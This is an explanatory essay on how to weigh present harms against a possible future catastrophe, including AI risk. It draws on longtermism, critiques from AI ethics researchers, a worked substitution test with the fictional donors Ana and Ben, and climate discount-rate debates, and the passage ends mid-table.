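# Weighing present harms against future catastrophe: facts, values and comparability

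## A certain harm now or a possible catastrophe later

Governments, charities and individual donors must divide limited money and attention between harms that people already suffer and disasters that may never happen. A health ministry can buy malaria nets or prepare for a possible pandemic. A foundation concerned with artificial intelligence can pay for investigations of biased hiring software or for research on how to keep control of far more capable systems. Some philosophers and campaigners defend present-harm priority, the view that harms now occurring, and close to certain, should come first. Others defend catastrophe priority, the view that lowering the chance of a vast future loss should come first.

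The second group is most concerned about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Both positions are about which kind of loss matters more, and a person can hold either while caring about both. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks that machines much smarter than people are a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but he adds that these are happening now and need urgent action (quoted in Häggström 2024, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*).

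### The case for each position

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave catastrophe priority its best-known form in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). The paper rates a risk by how many people it threatens, how badly it would affect them and how probable it is. An existential catastrophe is extreme on the first two counts because it would take away the whole human future along with the people alive at the time. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at any one time, each living about a century, there is room for 10<sup>16</sup> more human lives. Lowering the probability of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth 100 million lives on average. The calculation assumes that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person exists yet, which Bostrom treats as a simplification. From such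 figures he draws a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

Toby Ord, another philosopher, relies less on arithmetic. In *The Precipice* (2020) he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at about one in six. He argued that several moral starting points give people reason to guard against it, including what they owe to the earlier generations whose work they inherited.

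Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a more general thesis, strong longtermism, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). In a later chapter with Elliott Thornley, *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, they state it as the view that what people do today often matters most because of its effects on the distant future. Their moral premise is that all the consequences of an action matter, and that when they happen does not affect how much they matter.

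Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, set out the usual argument. Nuclear weapons, biotechnology and artificial intelligence have raised the risk of existential catastrophe to a worrying level, and societies can lower it, for instance through pandemic preparedness or technical work on AI safety. Because every later generation is at stake, even a tiny reduction in that risk is worth more on average than the best available work on near-term suffering, such as distributing bednets. Greaves and Tarsney assume these premises without defending them, and they limit the conclusion in two ways. It ranks actions by their value on the evidence available and leaves open what anyone is obliged to do. It is also compatible with a fairly modest shift of resources, perhaps less than 2 per cent of world output, since returns may fall as spending grows.

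On the other side, the most prominent voices in the dispute over AI include Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Emily Bender, a linguist. In a statement published by DAIR (2023), they and two co-authors argue that harms from AI are already happening and result from the acts of people and companies. Workers who filter the outputs of these systems suffer post-traumatic stress, companies profit from artists' work without permission, and immigrants face automated border controls. They argue that someone is responsible for each of these harms and that regulation could address them. They regard the risk from "powerful digital minds" as hypothetical and blame longtermism for directing concern towards it. They also want the people whom AI systems harm to have a say in setting priorities.

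A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that Price and Connelly (2023) contest in *Nature and the Machines*. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, warn against science fiction that passes for science and point out that experts have described the present risks of AI for many years. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) respond to a public statement in which researchers and executives called avoiding extinction from AI a global priority. They argue that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that anyone who believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everybody ought to be shutting down data centres at once.

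In *The Toxic Ideology of Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary makes a broader objection that does not depend on AI. She argues that longtermists, by valuing outcomes from an abstract, impersonal standpoint, lose sight of the social and economic arrangements that produce suffering now.

### The pause letter and the picture of two camps

Supporters of the two positions argued publicly in March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. By early May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and of Elon Musk. Its first footnote cited the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper, on the dangers of large language models, as evidence of profound risks. Gebru, Bender,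 Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote that paper according to Fox Business's *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, replied with the DAIR statement on 31 March.

They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but dismissed much of the rest as fearmongering that distracts from actual harm. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. That claim is too strong, because the letter listed machine-made propaganda as its first worry, objected to leaving decisions to "unelected tech leaders" and asked for legal liability for harm that AI causes. In an FAQ published the same day, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that not all signatories agreed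 with the letter completely.

In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue that such exchanges have been caricatured as a dispute between two camps, "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety". They first object to the names. Someone the police wrongly single out because of a biased system has a safety problem too, and a duty to future generations is as much a matter of ethics as a duty to present workers. "Short term" and "long term" are no better as labels, because bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, while loss of control over AI could do serious damage within a decade. Häggström, whose sympathies lie mostly with AI safety, wants to drop the time labels for the same reason. The two concerns differ more reliably in how certain the harm is than in when it occurs.

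Bristow and colleagues also find that members of both groups want firm regulation, doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously and support many of the same policies. On other questions, such as the danger of openly released models or how soon AI will do most economically useful work, opinions do not fall neatly into two sets. Longtermists also disagree among themselves. *Beyond Existential Risk* accepts strong longtermism for the sake of argument but still rejects maxipok, arguing that many other ways of improving the far future rival preventing existential catastrophe.

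Some of the differences remain despite this criticism. Bristow and colleagues first identify a difference in credence, or degree of belief. AI safety researchers generally think that continued progress will eventually make it possible to build autonomous systems that nobody can control, while AI ethics researchers give this a negligible probability for the foreseeable future. There is also a difference in values, which would remain whatever the probability. Safety research expresses mainly utilitarian values, which favour protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations. Ethics research expresses prioritarian or egalitarian values, which direct attention to the people who carry most of society's burdens. Bristow and colleagues note in an extended abstract of the paper that their description of the two stereotypes draws heavily on press articles, blogs and social media.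 It is therefore a better guide to how vocal participants talk than to how many people hold each view.

The objection is a reason not to sort people into groups, but it is less effective against the two positions themselves, which are answers to a question about a budget. The same person may hold catastrophe priority about pandemics and present-harm priority about AI, or may switch positions as the figures change.

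### Credence, expected value and a running example

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Human extinction has never happened, so a credence in it cannot be based on past frequencies. Bostrom therefore understands the probability of an existential catastrophe as roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence now available. He gives the example of an empty cave, which is unsafe for the purposes of your decision if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there.

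An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rescue attempt with one chance in ten of saving 50 people, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of five lives. A decision rule turns credences and values into a choice. The orthodox rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. One alternative, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

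Suppose now that a donor has one budget and two options. Option A prevents 1,000 deaths for certain. Option B lowers by an amount d the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people, which is roughly everyone alive. If every death counts equally and the donor maximises expected value, A is worth 1,000 lives and B is worth d × 8,000,000,000. The two are equally good when

d = 1,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.000000125,

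or 1 in 8 million. This figure is the break-even reduction. B is better when d is larger, and A is better when d is smaller.

The probability of the catastrophe is p if the donor does not fund option B and q if the donor does. The difference the budget makes is d = p − q. The following cases show how much p and d can differ.

| Chance of catastrophe without the money (p) | Share of that chance the money removes | Reduction (d) | Expected deaths prevented by B | Better option |
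|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | one millionth | 1 in 10 million | 800 | A |
| 1 in 10,000 | one hundredth | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | B |
| 1 in 10 million | all of it | 1 in 10 million | 800 | A |

In the first case, A is still the better choice even though the catastrophe is alarmingly likely, because the money barely changes the odds. B is better in the second case, where the catastrophe is a thousand times less likely. An estimate such as Ord's one in six is an estimate of p, so choosing between A and B also requires an estimate of what the spending would achieve. But spending cannot reduce the risk by more than p, so on these terms a donor who puts p below 1 in 8 million has to choose A.

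The choice also depends on the decision rule. With d at 1 in a million, expected value favours B by 8,000 lives to 1,000. Maximin favours A as long as B leaves any chance of catastrophe, because the worst outcome under either option is that the catastrophe happens anyway, and under A 1,000 people will at least have lived until then. Bostrom rejects maximin on similar grounds. Some risk of extinction always remains, he argues, so following the rule would mean everyone "partying as if there were no tomorrow". With d at 1 in a billion, expected value favours A by 1,000 lives to 8, but maxipok still selects B, as it does for any d above zero. Bostrom derived maxipok from calculations dominated by future lives, which this example does not count.

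It also measures both losses only in deaths, although much of what Gebru and Bender describe is exploitation and injustice, and it counts a death that somebody wrongfully causes the same as any other.

### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

Two donors who both understand the example may still choose differently. In *Ethics and Language* (1944), the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson distinguished two ways people can disagree, in belief and in attitude. Two doctors disagree in belief when they accept incompatible accounts of what caused an illness. Two friends planning dinner disagree in attitude when one wants to go to a restaurant that the other dislikes. They cannot both get what they want, even if they agree on every fact about the restaurant.

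Moral disputes usually involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. Stevenson's later essay *The Nature of Ethical Disagreement* (1948) describes a union that thinks wages ought to rise and a company that thinks they ought not to. The two sides may hold different beliefs about the cost of living or what the company can afford, but their opposed attitudes to a rise make the dispute an ethical one. Those attitudes determine which facts are relevant, and the dispute ends once they converge, even if some difference of belief remains. Evidence can end the dispute only to the extent that the opposed attitudes result from different beliefs.

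Two trustees might share control of the donor's budget, count every death equally and maximise expected value, but disagree about d. If one puts it at 1 in a million and the other at 1 in 100 million, the first will want B and the second will want A. Their attitudes to the grant conflict only because they hold different beliefs about what the money would do. If both instead accepted 1 in a million, one might still want A because the 1,000 people are victims of an injustice that the trustees could stop. Better evidence about the catastrophe would not resolve this disagreement. If they agreed on d and on the value of every life, but one used maximin, they would disagree about a decision rule, and Stevenson's pair of terms has no separate place for that.

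Stevenson tied his distinction to a contested theory that moral judgements mainly express attitudes rather than state facts. A philosopher who believes in moral truths can keep the distinction and say that the trustees who differ over injustice have different beliefs about morality. Those beliefs are still separate from any belief about the size of d.

In real disputes, factual beliefs and values are harder to separate. When Gebru, Bender and their co-authors call digital minds "imaginary" in DAIR's statement, they express a belief about what is likely. They also insist that builders answer for their products and that those harmed should have a say, and a higher probability of catastrophe would not obviously weaken these commitments. The statement gives no figure for the risk, so readers cannot tell whether a large one would change the group's priorities.

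## How to test whether a disagreement is about facts or values

Asking people what they would choose if they believed a risk was larger is a direct way to find out whether that belief would change their priorities. The substitution test turns this into a procedure by replacing one party's credences, or their moral weights, with the other party's to see whether their choice changes. The swap is hypothetical, so neither party has to change their mind.

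### The procedure

1. Fix the choice and the terms. Both parties have to rank the same options and use the important words in the same sense. In the running example the options are A and B, and d is again the cut in the chance of catastrophe that the money buys.
2. Write each party's ranking as a set of credences, a set of moral weights and a decision rule. Together these must reproduce the choice that the party really makes. If they do not, the description has left something out.
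3. Swap one component at a time and leave the others as they were.
4. Read off which swap changes the choice, for each party separately.

If swapping credences reverses both parties' choices and swapping moral weights reverses neither, their disagreement about this choice is factual. Their values may still differ, but not in a way that affects the choice. If swapping moral weights reverses both choices and swapping credences reverses neither, the disagreement is moral, though many disputes fit neither pattern.

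### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben share control of the donor's budget, and both maximise expected value. Ana thinks option B would lower the chance of the catastrophe by 1 in 100 million. She also gives a death in the catastrophe a tenth of the weight of a certain death now, because she thinks people who are certain to die without help have a stronger claim to it. Ben thinks B would lower the chance by 1 in a million, and he gives every death full weight.

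Option A scores 1,000 for both of them. The score of B is

d × 8,000,000,000 × w,

where w is the weight of a death in the catastrophe. Two credences and two weights make four combinations.

| Credence (d) | Weight (w) | Score of B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's, 1 in 100 million | Ana's, 0.1 | 8 | A |
| Ben's, 1 in a million | Ana's, 0.1 | 800 | A |
| Ana's, 1 in 100 million | Ben's, 1 | 80 | A |
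| Ben's, 1 in a million | Ben's, 1 | 8,000 | B |

Ana chooses A on her own inputs, and she would still choose A if she adopted only Ben's credence or only his weight. Ben chooses B on his own inputs, but he would switch to A if he adopted either one of Ana's. The question of whether they disagree about facts or values therefore has no single answer.

This is because Ana is further than Ben from the point where the options are equally good. B's score would have to rise 125-fold before she switched. Adopting Ben's credence would raise it 100-fold and adopting his weight would raise it tenfold, so someone who wants her to give the money to B has to persuade her on both. Ben's score for B has to fall only eightfold before he switches to A. Adopting either of Ana's inputs would lower it by more than that, so persuading him on one is enough.

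The share of the gap that each difference explains does not determine which swap changes the choice. That depends on where A's score of 1,000 falls between Ana's score of 8 for B and Ben's score of 8,000. Ben's score for B is 1,000 times Ana's because his credence is 100 times hers and his weight is 10 times hers. On a logarithmic scale, which counts powers of ten, the difference in credence makes up two thirds of the gap, whatever the order of the swaps. Measured in lives, the shares depend on the order. If Ana adopts Ben's credence first, her score rises by 792, and adopting his weight then adds 7,200. If she adopts his weight first, her score rises by 72, and adopting his credence then adds 7,920.

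A small change in Ana's moral view shows this. If she gives a death in the catastrophe a weight of 0.2, B scores 16 on her credence and 1,600 on Ben's, so adopting his credence alone would now move her to B. Adopting his weight alone would not, because B would still score only 80. Ben would switch to A if he adopted Ana's credence, but would stay with B if he adopted her new weight. The difference in credence therefore decides the dispute for both of them, although they still differ fivefold about the value of a life lost in the catastrophe. Ben's credence makes the options exactly equal at a weight of 0.125 and makes B better at any higher weight.

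The test uses only the figures that the two parties actually hold, so it helps to calculate the break-even reduction as well. With a weight of 0.1, Ana's is 1 in 800,000. Ben's estimate is just below that, so evidence for an estimate slightly higher than Ben's would change Ana's mind without any change in her values.

If she gave present claims absolute priority, no chance of preventing a later catastrophe could outweigh a claim that somebody has now, so no evidence would change her choice. Suppose she holds this view and accepts Ben's estimate of 1 in a million. She still chooses A, but their disagreement is now purely moral, because they agree on every relevant fact and each would make the other's choice if they swapped moral views. If she kept her own estimate of 1 in 100 million, however, giving up the absolute priority would not be enough to change her choice, because B would score only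 80 even at full weight.

Decision rules can be swapped in the same way. If Ana differed from Ben only in using maximin, adopting his rule would be the only swap that moved her to B. When two people differ in all three components, there are eight combinations to check instead of four.

### Climate discounting as a precedent

People in real disputes seldom state their inputs as plainly as Ana and Ben do. The best precedent is a dispute between economists over how much to spend now to prevent climate damage that will mostly fall on later generations. In 2006 the British economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the UK government that called for strong and early action. The American economist William Nordhaus, who had built one of the first models to combine the climate and the economy, favoured a more gradual start.

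Much of the difference came from the discount rate, the yearly rate at which economists mark down future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) gives the example that, at 3 per cent, £103 a year from now has a present value of £100. A loss L in t years has a present value of L / (1 + r)<sup>t</sup>, where r is the rate. Because the rate compounds, small differences in it lead to large differences in present value over a century.

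Economists often build the rate from parts by using the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg.

The first term, δ, is the rate of pure time preference. It discounts the well-being of later people simply because it comes later, which raises a separate moral question. The term g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. An extra pound is worth half as much to somebody who consumes twice as much if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

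The rule follows from these definitions. The value of a small gain in year t is proportional to e<sup>−δt</sup> × C<sub>t</sub><sup>−η</sup>, where C<sub>t</sub> is consumption per person in that year. If consumption grows steadily at rate g, the second factor shrinks at the rate ηg, so the product shrinks at the rate δ + ηg. Future losses therefore count for less partly because they are in the future and partly because the people who bear them will probably be richer.

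Stern used a δ of 0.1 per cent, an η of 1 and growth of about 1.3 per cent, which give a discount rate of 1.4 per cent. Nordhaus used a δ of 1.5 per cent, an η of 2 and growth of about 2 per cent, which give 5.5 per cent. The following table applies the substitution test to a loss of $1 million in 100 years.

| Pure time preference and η | Growth | Discount rate | Present value of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
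| Stern's | Stern's | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Stern's | Nordhaus's | 2.1% | $125,000 |
| Nordhaus's | Stern's | 4.1% | $18,000 |
| Nordhaus's | Nordhaus's | 5.5% | $4,700 |

The loss matters about 53 times as much with Stern's inputs as with Nordhaus's. The gap is narrower if Nordhaus's rate is 4.5 per cent, the long-term figure that *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) takes from his 2008 book. Nordhaus's δ and η produce that rate when growth is 1.5 per cent, and the loss is then worth about $12,000 today.

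Suppose a government could prevent the loss for certain by spending $100,000 today. The project is worthwhile on Stern's inputs but not on Nordhaus's. Swapping only the growth forecasts changes neither conclusion, while swapping δ and η together reverses both. If δ and η are moral inputs, the disagreement over this project is moral. If the project cost $150,000, the diagnosis would be different, because Nordhaus's growth forecast alone would reverse Stern's conclusion. As with Ana and Ben, the result applies to a particular choice and may not hold for the dispute as a whole.

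Nordhaus (2007) did half of this test in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*. He argued that the case for extreme immediate action depended decisively on combining a near-zero time discount rate with a particular utility function, and that it would not hold if those assumptions changed. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was also sceptical of the low rate, but he thought economists were much less sure which rate to use than the debate suggested.

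However, δ and η are hard to classify as moral inputs, because Stern and Nordhaus chose them for different reasons. Stern chose them mainly on ethical grounds, to express a duty to later generations. Nordhaus chose them to describe an economy, so that the resulting rate would match the returns people actually earn on capital. His approach rests on opportunity cost. If investments yield 5.5 per cent a year, $4,700 invested today grows to roughly $1 million in a century, so a government that spends $100,000 today to prevent a $1 million loss a century from now has apparently passed up a much larger benefit for the same future people. Stern's supporters can reply that nobody may actually set the money aside for those people.

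### What the discounting survey found

Weitzman had earlier asked more than 2,000 economists which discount rate to use for climate policy. Their answers ranged from −3 to 27 per cent, but he did not ask for their reasons. Drupp and his co-authors looked for those reasons by asking experts for the parts of the rate as well as the rate itself.

Of the 627 economists identified as having published on discounting in leading journals, 185 gave numerical answers to a 2014 survey. They were asked to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects whose effects last for more than a century. They forecast growth and the risk-free interest rate, recommended values for δ and η, and stated how much weight the organisation should give to justice towards future generations relative to forecasts of financial returns. They then recommended a discount rate and gave the lowest and highest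 rates they would be comfortable with.

| Question | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of consumption per person | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2% to 5% |
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0% to 8% |
| Value of η | 1 | 1.35 | 0 to 5 |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2% | 2.4% | 0% to 6% |
| Weight on justice rather than financial returns | 70% | 61.5% | 0% to 100% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2.3% | 0% to 10% |

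The experts disagreed about both kinds of input. The most common value for δ was zero, and 38 per cent of respondents put it at 0.1 per cent or lower, as Stern did, but the other answers ranged well above that. The experts' forecasts also varied, and three expected consumption per person to shrink. Eighty per cent gave some weight to both justice and financial returns, rather than treating the question as wholly ethical or wholly empirical. The choice of approach had a large effect on the recommended rate. On the survey's estimates, an expert who relied only on financial returns would recommend a rate 2 percentage points higher than one who relied only on justice.

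The survey also shows how hard the second step of the test can be. Drupp and colleagues put each expert's own values of δ, η and g into the Ramsey rule and compared the result with the rate that the expert recommended. The two matched for only 36 respondents. On average, the rule gave 3.5 per cent, compared with the 2.3 per cent the experts recommended. If all the experts had been applying the rule, those whose δ was one percentage point higher would have recommended a rate one point higher, with ηg held fixed. Their recommended rate was only about a third of a point higher.

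So for most of these experts, the three inputs do not produce the rate they recommend, and changing one input would be a poor way to predict their new recommendation. Their comments identify some of the missing factors. Some wanted a lower rate because future growth is uncertain, or because environmental goods will become scarcer relative to other goods. Others wanted a higher rate because governments could earn more by investing elsewhere.

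The standard adjustment for uncertain growth cannot account for the whole difference. An extended version of the Ramsey rule subtracts 0.5η(η + 1)σ² from the discount rate, where σ measures how much growth varies from year to year. With η at 1 and σ at 3.6 per cent, a conventional estimate, this lowers the rate by only 0.13 of a percentage point. For the 97 experts who recommended a lower rate than the simple rule implies, σ would have to average 11 per cent to explain the gap. They may have had in mind worse shocks, such as a depression, or factors that the rule omits.

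Despite all this, the experts came close to agreeing on a number. More than three quarters said they would be comfortable with a rate of 2 per cent, while 58 per cent could accept Stern's 1.4 per cent and 31 per cent could accept Nordhaus's 4.5 per cent. A government that has to pick one rate may find this level of agreement sufficient.

Whether experts disagree about facts or values still matters when someone has to combine their answers. One proposal is to average the experts' present values. If half of them favoured a discount rate of 1.4 per cent and half favoured 5.5 per cent, the average present value of the $1 million loss would be about $127,000, equivalent to a single rate of 2.1 per cent. Averaging the rates first would give 3.45 per cent and a present value of about $34,000. Drupp and his co-authors cite work by Freeman and Groom showing that the right way to weight the answers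 depends on whether the experts are making uncertain forecasts or disagree in their value judgements. Someone who treats a moral disagreement as a set of uncertain forecasts may therefore combine the answers wrongly.

### When one number has two meanings

The substitution test can give the wrong diagnosis even when both parties state exact figures. Ana's weight of 0.1 was meant as a moral judgement about the strength of people's claims. But suppose she chose it because she distrusts speculative estimates and marks them down tenfold. That is a judgement about probability, so the correct description is that she gives every death full weight and puts d at 1 in a billion. B still scores 8, but the diagnosis changes. She and Ben no longer differ in their moral weights, and substituting his credence alone would raise the score to 8,000 and lead her to choose B.

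The discounting debate has the same problem with δ. Dasgupta (2006), commenting on Stern's work, calls δ the "time/risk discount rate" because it can reflect risk as well as impatience. Stern thought that the passage of time alone has no moral importance. He set δ at 0.1 per cent to allow for the chance that humanity will not survive to enjoy the benefits, so his figure is a factual estimate. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year implies a nearly 10 per cent chance of extinction over a century.

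One economist in the survey wanted δ to reflect catastrophic risk and suggested about 0.2 per cent. A yearly risk of that size comes to about 18 per cent over a century, close to Ord's one in six for existential catastrophe. Another respondent could give the same figure because he cares slightly less about later people. Swapping the whole of δ would mix up these two reasons, so a careful test has to list the risk of extinction and the moral discount separately.

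The same caution applies to η. Dasgupta treats it as a judgement about how to trade off the well-being of different people, whenever they live. But *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review* points out that the conventional model uses the same number for both aversion to inequality and aversion to risk. Two economists who both set η at 2 may have unrelated reasons for doing so, and would disagree in a case where only one of those reasons applied. Drupp and his co-authors acknowledge that their respondents may have understood η in several of these ways.

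### When people agree for different reasons

The test starts from a difference in choice, so it can't be applied when two parties recommend the same thing. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, gave philosophers who had written about discounting the same survey as economists. Philosophers recommended a median discount rate of 2.4 per cent and economists 2 per cent, and the mean was 2.27 per cent in both groups.

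The philosophers gave less weight to time itself, with a median δ of 0.075 per cent against the economists' 0.5 per cent. But their median η was higher, at 1.25 against 1. A higher η reduces the weight of future losses when people are growing richer, so the two differences work against each other. When Nesje and colleagues entered these values in an updated version of Nordhaus's climate model, the estimated damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020 was $219 with the philosophers' values and $227 with the economists'. Both sets of values led to warming of about 1.4°C by the end of the century.

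Under the Ramsey rule, this agreement depends on the growth rate. At a growth rate of 1.7 per cent, both pairs of values give a discount rate of 2.2 per cent. If consumption stopped growing, the philosophers' rate would be 0.075 per cent and the economists' 0.5 per cent, so a loss in 100 years would matter about one and a half times as much on the philosophers' values as on the economists'. One philosopher in the survey thought that climate change might push growth as low as −2 per cent. Swapping one value at a time also reveals the difference. With growth at 1.7 per cent, giving the philosophers the economists' δ would raise their rate to 2.6 per cent, and giving them the economists' η would lower it to 1.8 per cent.

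This evidence is thinner than that from the survey of economists. Of the 46 philosophers the researchers identified, 29 replied and only 15 gave any numbers, with as few as ten answers to some questions. No individual philosopher gave the median pair of values. Several respondents objected to the framework itself, and one argued that the ethical question can be answered only after the factual ones, so nobody can assign a percentage to each. That objection is a reason not to read too much into a figure such as the two thirds of the gap between Ana and Ben.

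Agreement of this kind is common outside economics too. Ana and Ben might both support a law that makes companies liable for harm from AI, Ana because it would compensate people who are already suffering and Ben because it would slow the development of dangerous systems. They would disagree about an exemption for research laboratories or a cap on small claims. To find out where two allies differ, somebody has to vary the case until they recommend different things, and only then begin to swap.

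### When people adjust the inputs

The test also assumes that a person's other inputs would stay fixed when one changes. This assumption fails for Nordhaus, who chose δ and η together to match market returns, so a lower δ would require a higher η. With growth at 2 per cent, Stern's δ of 0.1 per cent needs an η of 2.7 to keep the rate at 5.5 per cent. Giving Nordhaus Stern's δ and leaving his η at 2 describes a position he had no reason to hold. The underlying dispute is about whether market returns should fix the rate, so the test should swap his method of choosing the numbers.

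Other adjustments are harder to defend. Suppose Ana comes to believe B would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 500,000. With her weight of 0.1, B now scores 1,600 and she should switch to it. If she then cuts the weight to 0.05, B scores 800 and A is ahead again. Ben could likewise keep favoring B by raising his estimate of d whenever someone persuaded him to lower his weights. The stated inputs don't explain the choice in either case, so a swap would give a false diagnosis.

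One precaution is to ask people for their inputs before their conclusion, as Drupp and his co-authors did. This is a limited safeguard with experts who know the formula and can see where their answers lead, although the economists' inputs fit their recommended rates poorly, which suggests that few of them worked backwards through the Ramsey rule. A second precaution is to try the same inputs on a choice in which the person has less at stake. If Ana discounts deaths in a possible catastrophe because certain victims have stronger claims, she should apply a similar discount when a city chooses between treating patients now and building a barrier against a rare flood. If she gives the flood's victims full weight, she should explain the difference, and until she does, her 0.1 is weak evidence of what she values. Ben's credence is harder to check, because value judgements can enter into a factual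 estimate, but he can at least be asked what he would expect to observe if his 1 in a million were too high.

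## The factual questions, and how far evidence can settle them

Suppose Ana and Ben now agree on values. Both give every death full weight, whenever it happens, and both still maximise expected value. The choice between options A and B then depends on four facts: how likely the catastrophe is, how much the money would lower that likelihood, how long the benefit would last, and how many present deaths the same money could prevent.

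Present deaths are the easiest to estimate, because researchers can compare people who received a treatment with people who did not. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000. At that price, option A costs $3 million.

The effect of spending $3 million on option B is far less certain. Tarsney compares his deliberately low figure with two estimates from 2017. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that $250 billion of biosecurity spending would remove at least 1 per cent of the risk that misused biotechnology causes human extinction within a century. They put that risk between 1.6 in a million and 2 in 100. Todd estimated that $100 billion could lower the total risk of extinction by one percentage point. The following table scales these figures to smaller budgets and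 assumes that extinction would kill 8 billion people.

| Basis of the estimate | Cut in risk per $1 million | Expected deaths prevented by $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Tarsney's low figure | 2 in 100 trillion | 0.0005 |
| Biosecurity, lowest estimate of the risk | 6.4 in 100 trillion | 0.0015 |
| Biosecurity, highest estimate of the risk | 8 in 10 billion | 19 |
| Extinction risk in general | 1 in 10 million | 2,400 |

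Only Todd's estimate makes B better than A, and it is 5 million times the lowest estimate. Tarsney warns against taking any of these numbers too seriously. He reached his own by assuming that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by one percentage point if it devoted all its labour to that goal, and then calculating how much of that labour $1 million buys. He thinks the result is almost certainly far too pessimistic, since early work on a neglected problem usually achieves more than later work. The two biosecurity rows differ 12,500-fold only because they use different estimates of the risk, and forecasters also disagree widely about the risk from AI.

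### Why a high risk is not enough

The table leaves out later generations. If Ana and Ben count them, the value of preventing a catastrophe depends on how long humanity would survive afterwards. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad uses a model of Ord's to show that, for people who think the risk is high, this weakens the case for catastrophe priority.

Let each century of human existence have the value v, and let r be the risk of extinction in every century. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

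v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the whole future is worth only 4v. At 0.1 per cent it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which together make v/r. The gain is therefore

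fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r has cancelled out, because a higher risk gives the donor more to remove but shortens the future in the same proportion. With r at 0.2 and f at 0.01, the chance of survival rises from 0.8 to 0.802 and the future it protects is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.002 × 5v = 0.01v. With r at 0.002, the same proportional cut raises the chance of survival by only 0.00002 but protects a future worth 500v, so the gain is again 0.01v. Even removing this century's risk completely would gain no more than v.

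Pessimists have a weaker case for reducing the risk if we compare cuts of the same absolute size, which may seem fairer because halving a large risk could be harder than halving a small one. An absolute cut of d is worth dv/r, so lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005v when r is 20 per cent and 0.5v when r is 0.2 per cent.

Thorstad also considers futures that improve with time. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, cutting a 20 per cent risk by 1 per cent is worth 0.05v. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 0.45v. If it grows with the cube, which might describe people settling space in all directions, the cut is worth about 6v. Faster growth raises the value of prevention, but it also makes that value fall more steeply as risk rises. With cubic growth, the same 1 per cent cut is worth about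 7.5 million v when the risk is 0.2 per cent. Even a programme that lowered the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five ninths of v if value did not grow and the risk started at 20 per cent.

None of this affects the case for protecting people alive today. Thorstad accepts that some efforts may be cheap enough to justify by the benefit to them alone, and the running example counts only that benefit for option B.

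### The time of perils

The result changes if today's risk is temporary. According to the time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has acquired the means to destroy itself before learning to control them, and will be much safer if it survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one. Cutting this century's risk by 1 per cent of its level still raises the chance of survival by 0.002, but surviving is now worth v for this century plus an expected 999v for later ones. The gain is therefore 2v, 200 times as much as when the risk stayed at 20 per cent.

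In the general case the dangerous period lasts N centuries. If V<sub>safe</sub> is the value of a future at the lower risk, the gain is

fv[1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>] + fr(1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup> × V<sub>safe</sub>.

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period and can't exceed fv. The second is the improved chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of safety. The next table applies this formula to a 1 per cent cut in this century's risk, with r at 20 per cent.

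| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
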